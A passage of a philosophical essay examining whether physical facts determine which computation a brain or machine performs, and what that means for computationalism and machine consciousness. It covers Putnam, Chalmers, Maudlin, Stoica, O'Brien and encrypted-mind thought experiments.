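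McLean then examines the arguments that had once persuaded him. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't depend on one particular kind of brain, because an octopus can feel pain although its nervous system is very different from a human one. McLean replies that we don't know that octopus pain feels like human pain. Both make an animal avoid injury, but we could infer from this that they feel alike only if we already assumed that a feeling is whatever plays a certain role. McLean seems right about the exact quality of the pain, but Putnam's example still suggests that very different nervous systems can produce pain of some kind. It doesn't show that a machine could, since octopuses and humans are both living things with neurons.

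He thinks the argument from progress in AI is similarly circular. The argument is that machines have learned to play chess, recognise images and use language, so perhaps they will eventually be conscious too. That follows only if consciousness is another ability of the same kind.

Both of McLean's claims require the simulation to have *the same* experience as the original brain, and he acknowledges that his arguments have much less force against the claim that it would have some experience. Step 4 requires only that the computer have a mind, so it could hold even if his objections to the practical claim succeed.

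He also thinks that AI could be conscious even if computationalism is false. Borrowing an example from Cao, he notes that nobody could make a working bicycle chain out of Swiss cheese, because what a thing does limits what it can be made of. If some physical property produces experience and is also useful for thinking, engineers building more capable machines might include it without knowing. The machine would then have a mind partly because of its hardware, and running the same program on other hardware might not produce one.

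His objection to the theoretical claim is that the program a system runs depends on how someone chooses to describe the system, but whether the system is in pain does not. Lerchner (2026) defends a similar view in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. If they are right, even a perfect simulation of every atom would not settle whether anyone felt pain.

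## Whether physical facts settle which computation a brain performs

McLean's objection to simulating every atom of a brain threatens step 2 of the argument as well as step 4. Suppose the physical facts about Anna's brain fit two computations equally well, and only one of them amounts to having a headache. According to computationalism, she has a headache if her brain performs that one. But if no physical fact settles which one her brain performs, her headache depends on something non-physical. The theory behind step 4 would then require non-physical facts, which step 2 excludes.

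A physical system implements a computation when it carries out that computation. On the simplest account, it does so if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two sequences of states match.

### A gate with two readings

A simple electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
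| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A logic gate might output 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true" and 0 volts means "false", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If the labels are swapped, it computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is true. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, counts eight readings of such a device, because someone could choose the labels separately for each of the three wires.

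O'Brien answers that AND and OR are the same computation here, written in different symbols. A blog post on the example, *Interpreting AND as OR* (2019), also treats them as mirror images. Swapping every "true" and "false" in a record of the gate computing AND gives a correct record of it computing OR. O'Brien's answer seems right, and it also works for Stoica's other readings, which one can translate wire by wire. If a mind is a pattern of steps, relabelling the steps should not change it.

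### Three voltage levels

The answer fails for some slightly more complicated devices, such as those that the philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, uses to argue that one device can perform several computations. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To read it as a true-or-false device, someone has to decide whether medium counts as true:

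| Inputs | Output | If only high is true | If medium and high are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | false, false → false |
| low, medium | medium | false, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, high | medium | false, true → false | false, true → true |
| medium, medium | medium | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| medium, high | medium | false, true → false | true, true → true |
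| high, high | high | true, true → true | true, true → true |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. No swap of symbols turns one record into the other, because three rows have the same entry under AND but three different entries under OR.

Defenders of mechanistic accounts say that a device's physical states, and how they affect one another, determine what it computes. On this view, the gate follows a single rule for three voltage levels, and AND and OR are both simplified summaries of that rule. Dewhurst defends a mechanistic account against Mark Sprevak, who argues that we must know what the voltages represent to identify a computation.

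Shagrir agrees with Sprevak that representation matters. He imagines a device that controls a robot arm. In one setting the arm moves when something touches either of two sensors, and in another it moves only when something touches both, although the device's internal organisation is the same. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent in each setting determines whether the device computes OR or AND. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* objects that ordinary causes explain the difference, because the sensors send higher voltages in one setting than in the other. It argues that a full description of what the device does at every voltage settles what it computes.

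The mechanistic answer works well for the gate because the full table includes everything that matters. It is harder to apply to a brain, where voltages vary continuously and someone has to decide how finely to group them. Without any grouping, the description includes every physical detail, so only a physical duplicate would match it. Computationalists want a coarser description that a silicon machine could also satisfy, so they have to justify one grouping over the others.

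The semantic answer can also be physicalist if a brain state represents something because of its causal links to the world. But then what a brain computes depends partly on its surroundings, and a simulated brain with different surroundings might not perform the same computation.

### Putnam's argument about ordinary objects

Hilary Putnam helped introduce the computational view of the mind in the 1960s. By 1988 he thought it faced a severe difficulty, because every ordinary open system "is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which. An open system is one exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity. Putnam argued that these influences keep it from ever being in exactly the same state twice.

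Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, illustrate the method with a system observed once a minute from 12:00 to 12:07. Suppose the system is a rock, and call its eight successive states S0 to S7. To make the rock implement an automaton that alternates between 1 and 0, we can group its states like this:

- The rock is in state 1 whenever it is in S0, S2, S4 or S6.
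- The rock is in state 0 whenever it is in S1, S3, S5 or S7.

The rock has then gone through the sequence 10101010. To get 11110000 instead, we could put the first four states in one group and the last four in the other, without changing anything about the rock. With enough moments, we could match its history to the record of a brain simulation.

John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. The computer scientist John Mark Bishop applies this to minds, arguing that if running the right program is enough for consciousness, every rock contains a vast number of conscious minds, which he calls pixies. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that computationalism is false.

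### Chalmers's reply

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that Putnam's pairing covers only what actually happened, whereas a real computer would also have followed its rules in circumstances that did not arise. For example, if someone had pressed the button at a different moment on the lamp with two memory cells, the flashes would have changed as its rules specify. The pairing for the rock has no entry for that case, because we made it from the rock's actual history.

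Chalmers noticed that this requirement isn't strict enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial. The clock guarantees a fixed sequence of states, and each position of the dial provides another sequence, which can stand for what the automaton would have done from a different starting state. The rock would then implement every automaton without inputs.

He therefore added the requirement that the system have one part for x and another for y, and that each part affect the others as the rules specify. A machine with twenty on-off parts has about a million possible states, and a system that implements it must be disposed to move from each to the correct next state. We have no reason to think an ordinary rock contains twenty parts related in this way.

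The requirement also helps against another of Putnam's arguments. He held that any object with the right inputs and outputs has internal states that fit, so computationalism amounts to the view that only behaviour matters. But the giant lookup table has the right inputs and outputs and still fails Chalmers's test, because nothing in it corresponds to y.

Chalmers's reply gives a good reason to deny that every rock runs every program, but it does not show that a brain runs only one. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement many computations at once. The gate with three voltage levels meets his requirements on both readings, because on each it would have responded correctly to every input.

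### Whether choosing one computation takes a non-physical fact

Hemmo and Shenker think that this remaining multiplicity is enough to cause trouble. They argue roughly as follows:

1. There are many ways to group a brain's exact physical states, and several groupings yield different computations.
2. As far as fundamental physics is concerned, all the groupings are equally real.
3. The brain's surroundings cannot select one. Muscles respond to certain features of the brain, but a muscle also has many features, and different forces link different features of the muscle to different features of the brain.
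4. To select among the muscle's features, one would have to appeal to something else in the surroundings, and the same problem would arise again.
5. So either a non-physical fact selects the computation, or some physical feature of the brain simply is the experience.

They choose the second option in step 5, which keeps physicalism but gives up computationalism. On their view, people can describe a headache as a computation when that is convenient, but it is a headache because of the physical feature, so a computer that ran the same program without that feature would not have a headache.

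A computationalist can reply that a system can perform many computations and still perform definite ones. If the gate computes both AND and OR, the physical facts determine that it computes both, and any physical duplicate would do the same. Only someone who insists that one of the two is the real computation needs a non-physical fact. Anna's brain might similarly perform thousands of computations, of which only one is complicated enough in the right way to be a mind. If two were, her brain would have two minds. That would be very strange, but her physical duplicate's brain would also have two, so supervenience would still hold.

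Hemmo and Shenker also argue that physicalists can't accept that physically different systems can have the same mental state. If neurons and chips can both produce headaches, they ask what makes both states headaches. They argue that if the answer is a list of the states that count, the list is a non-physical fact. But the answer doesn't seem to require a list. A bronze statue and its plaster cast have the same shape, and we can explain why without one. If the neurons affect one another in the same pattern as the chips do, that pattern is a physical feature that both systems share.

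Another response is that observers decide which computation a system performs. Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, hold that computation is never an intrinsic property of a physical system. People describe a laptop as running a program because they built it to make that description useful.

This may be right about laptops, but Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that it cannot be right about consciousness. If Anna's brain has experiences only because an observer interprets it in a certain way, the observer's experiences need another observer, and so on without end. A neighbour could also stop Anna's headache by interpreting her brain differently. Percy adds that someone must decide where a system ends. If a laptop displays a sum and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user, the relevant algorithm might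 run in the laptop alone or in both together. Percy doubts that any current computational theory of consciousness avoids all these choices, but thinks some complex algorithms might.

### Kripke's argument about rules

Saul Kripke developed a related argument against computationalism in the early 1980s. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, turns it against physicalism. His example is a device that Edward Stabler described in 1987, a wire that passes on electrical pulses. If three pulses go in, three come out, so the wire seems to compute the identity function, which gives back whatever number it receives. Now suppose that when more than ten pulses go in, nothing comes out. The wire's behaviour fits two rules:

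identity(n) = n for every n

quidentity(n) = n if n is 10 or less, and 0 if n is more than 10

The wire could be an identity device that breaks down after ten pulses or a quidentity device that works perfectly. Stabler answered that the wire computes identity because it would give the right answer for every number if it went on working normally for long enough. Jeff Buechner objected that this is circular, because if the wire's rule is quidentity, working normally means producing nothing when eleven pulses go in.

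Every physical device wears out and has limited capacity, so Ramos-Díaz concludes that physical facts never determine which rule a device follows. He also argues that a device can't follow two conflicting rules at once. But people do follow definite rules when they do mathematics, so he infers that human thought goes beyond the physical.

The conflict is less serious than it looks. When eleven pulses go in, the wire produces nothing, which is correct by one rule and wrong by the other, just as a swimming time can be good by a school's standards and poor by Olympic ones. Physical facts settle what the wire does with each number of pulses, and a computationalist can say that only this finite pattern is relevant to a mind. It is hard to see why a headache should depend on which infinite function a brain would compute if it never wore out.

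It is also unclear whether giving up physicalism would help. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asked what makes it true that someone who has added only small numbers means addition rather than a rule that gives different answers for larger ones. He found no answer in the person's behaviour, mental images or feelings. A dualist therefore still has to explain how a non-physical mind settles cases it has never considered.

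### What number a computer is thinking of

Stoica argues that a computer can't think unambiguously of anything, even a number. He proves that under common conditions, someone can reinterpret the final state of a calculation as the final state of the same program with any other input.

Stoica demonstrates this with coins. Two friends have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, and want to share them equally. There are 64 ways to divide the six coins. His program checks only the most unfair one, in which one friend gets everything and the difference is 60 cents. He then decodes this result into the results for all the other divisions, and concludes that the computer performed those calculations too.

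We can check what the decoding involves. If the friend with all the coins hands over a 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin, the new difference is:

60 − 2 × (5 + 25) = 0

This division is fair, but getting from 60 to 0 requires knowing what those two coins are worth, and Stoica's decoding formula contains their values. Stoica considers the objection that he is undoing one calculation and performing another, and replies that the formula does the decoding in a single step. Even in a single step, the decoder still does the arithmetic for the new division.

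Stoica extends the claim to an AI on a server that adds a personal remark to each answer. It might calculate the number seven and remark that it reminds it of Snow White. With a suitable key, someone could decode the same final state as that of an AI that calculated three and thought of D'Artagnan. Stoica concludes that there is no fact about which number the AI had in mind. But his general method for making the key is to run the whole computation backwards, change the input and run it forwards again, so the thought of D'Artagnan would come from the decoder.

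Stoica rejects Chalmers's requirement about parts because a computer can simulate machines built differently from itself. If parts had to match, he argues, there could be no general-purpose computers. A looser requirement, that the simulated machine's state be easy to read off, avoids this problem. A laptop that simulates the lamp stores x and y in memory, and anyone who knows where they are can read them off at every step with almost no work. D'Artagnan and the program in Searle's wall can't be read off this easily.

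This suggests that a system performs a computation only if the decoder does little of the computing. But "little" is a matter of degree. O'Brien objects to answers of this kind because a mind seems either to exist or not to exist, rather than to half exist when the interpretation is somewhat awkward.

Stoica also argues that if your brain carried all the minds that someone could decode from it, nearly all of them would have very inconsistent beliefs, such as that they live on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. Your beliefs are fairly consistent, so he concludes that your mind is probably not one of these computations. This assumes that every decoding counts equally as a mind. A computationalist can reject that assumption by requiring the brain, rather than the decoding, to do most of the computing.

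### Machinery that never moves

Chalmers's reply makes implementation depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Tim Maudlin turned this into a problem for computationalism in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989):

1. Suppose an ordinary computer has a certain experience when it runs a program on a particular input.
2. Maudlin designs a machine called Olympia that goes through the same sequence of states by a trivial motion. An arm moves along a row of water troughs that someone has arranged in advance for this one input.
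3. Olympia would go wrong if the input were different. Maudlin therefore connects copies of the ordinary computer, which would take over if anything departed from the expected sequence.
4. On the actual run nothing does, so the copies never start. While they are connected, Olympia implements the program. If someone jams them, it doesn't.
5. Olympia moves in exactly the same way in both cases. So if implementing the program is what matters, machinery that never moves determines whether there is an experience.

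Maudlin finds this unacceptable and takes it as a reason to doubt computationalism. Bishop reaches a similar conclusion with a version of gradual replacement in which an engineer replaces the "if" instructions in a robot's program, one at a time, with the steps the robot will actually take.

The best physicalist reply is that what idle machinery would do is a physical fact. If a man sits happily in a room and never tries the door, whether he is free to leave still depends on whether it is locked. Similarly, in integrated information theory, silent neurons matter because of what they would do in other circumstances. Experience could therefore depend on everything physical about a machine, including the state of its idle parts. This view is consistent, but it's hard to believe that a pain could end because someone jammed a gear that was never going to turn.

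The logician Bruno Marchal published a similar argument in 1988 and drew the opposite conclusion. He imagines a network of light-operated gates that carries out the computation for a dream. Someone films the network and later projects the film onto it, so that the light produces the right activity wherever a gate has failed. Once every gate has failed, the film produces the same activity as before, but nothing is being computed. Marchal is convinced that the dreamer's experience belongs to the computation, so he denies that the experience depends on physical activity at all.

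Marchal holds that experiences belong to computations as mathematical objects. Arithmetic contains a program that runs every possible program a few steps at a time, and infinitely many of those runs pass through Anna's present state of mind. Her next experience depends on all of them. On this view, the laws of physics must be statistical regularities among computations, and matter is not basic. Marchal thinks this can be tested, but nobody has derived the known laws, such as those of gravity or electromagnetism, in this way.

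### O'Brien's Platonism

O'Brien also keeps computationalism and gives up ordinary physicalism. In *Rescuing Computationalism with Platonism* (2016), he imagines a man who carries out the program for a mind by hand. When the man goes home to sleep, does the mind still exist? If a colleague repeats every step to check for mistakes, are there two minds or one? What if the colleague does so a thousand years later? O'Brien doubts that physical facts could settle such questions.

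O'Brien concludes that the mind is the algorithm itself, or a run of it on particular inputs. As a Platonist about mathematics, he thinks algorithms exist timelessly, whether or not anything runs them. In his view, brains don't create minds, just as bees didn't invent the hexagonal pattern of a honeycomb but discovered it and found it useful. A simulation lets us observe a mind that exists anyway, so unplugging one kills nobody. Bishop's pixies exist too, but they aren't in the rocks, and smashing a rock doesn't affect them. O'Brien admits that people might call this a kind of dualism, but he considers himself a monist because, like Tegmark, he thinks the physical world is also a mathematical structure.

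A commenter objected that a pixie now seems to relate to its rock just as a person relates to their body. O'Brien answered that people's minds interact with the world through their senses and bodies. A pixie could interact with the world only if someone built a decoder, which would itself be a supercomputer.

This is a reasonable way to tell people from pixies, but it relies on the causal facts that Chalmers and the mechanists use. If those facts can determine which algorithm acts through Anna's body, a physicalist can use them to determine which computation her brain performs. O'Brien's view also changes what step 4 means. A computer running the right program would not create a mind, because the mind would exist even if nobody had built the computer.

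### A mind under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. As a toy example, suppose Anna hides numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, 7. She turns 3 into 21 and 4 into 28, and sends the results to a stranger. The stranger adds them to get 49 without knowing the key, and Anna divides 49 by the key to get 7, the sum of 3 and 4. In 2009 Craig Gentry proposed the first scheme that can run any program on encrypted data, using much more secure encryption than Anna's.

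In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a message posted to a mailing list in January 2017, Jason Resch imagines giving someone an encrypted file of his brain state. The recipient computes a year of the brain's activity and returns the result, which only Resch can decrypt.

On October 22, 2025, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, used a thought experiment of Aaronson's to argue that such minds create a problem for physicalism:

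1. Suppose a computer running a certain program is conscious.
2. It is still conscious if someone encrypts the computation and keeps the key nearby.
3. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference, so moving it a light-year away in small steps makes none either.
4. Destroying the distant key also makes no difference, because the computer has no way of detecting what happened to it.
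5. So there could be a conscious mind under encryption with no key anywhere.
6. The mind would know what it believed, but nobody could feasibly work out its beliefs from the present physical state of the universe, even with a quantum computer.

jessicata considers three explanations. The mind might know things that nobody could feasibly work out even from complete knowledge of reality. Alternatively, reality might have more computing power than physics allows, or contain more information than physicists describe. jessicata favours the last two and thinks that either would make strict physicalism false, though the post also expresses a good deal of uncertainty.

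A commenter in the discussion of *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* replied that physical facts can determine something that nobody can feasibly calculate from them. Even someone who knew the state of every particle in the air might be unable to calculate exactly how a rainbow looks to an observer, but nobody concludes that the rainbow is non-physical. jessicata was not sure that the rainbow is so hard to calculate. A clearer example is a number with a million digits, which has definite prime factors even if nobody ever has the time to find them.

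This reply seems correct. Jessicata's argument assumes that exactly one mental state goes with each physical state. The encrypted mind's beliefs therefore could not have been different unless some physical fact were different, so what it believes is not a non-physical fact. A computationalist can also distinguish this mind from the AI that thought of D'Artagnan. Finding the key to the encrypted mind is hard, but decoding the mind with that key takes little work, because the computer has already done the thinking.
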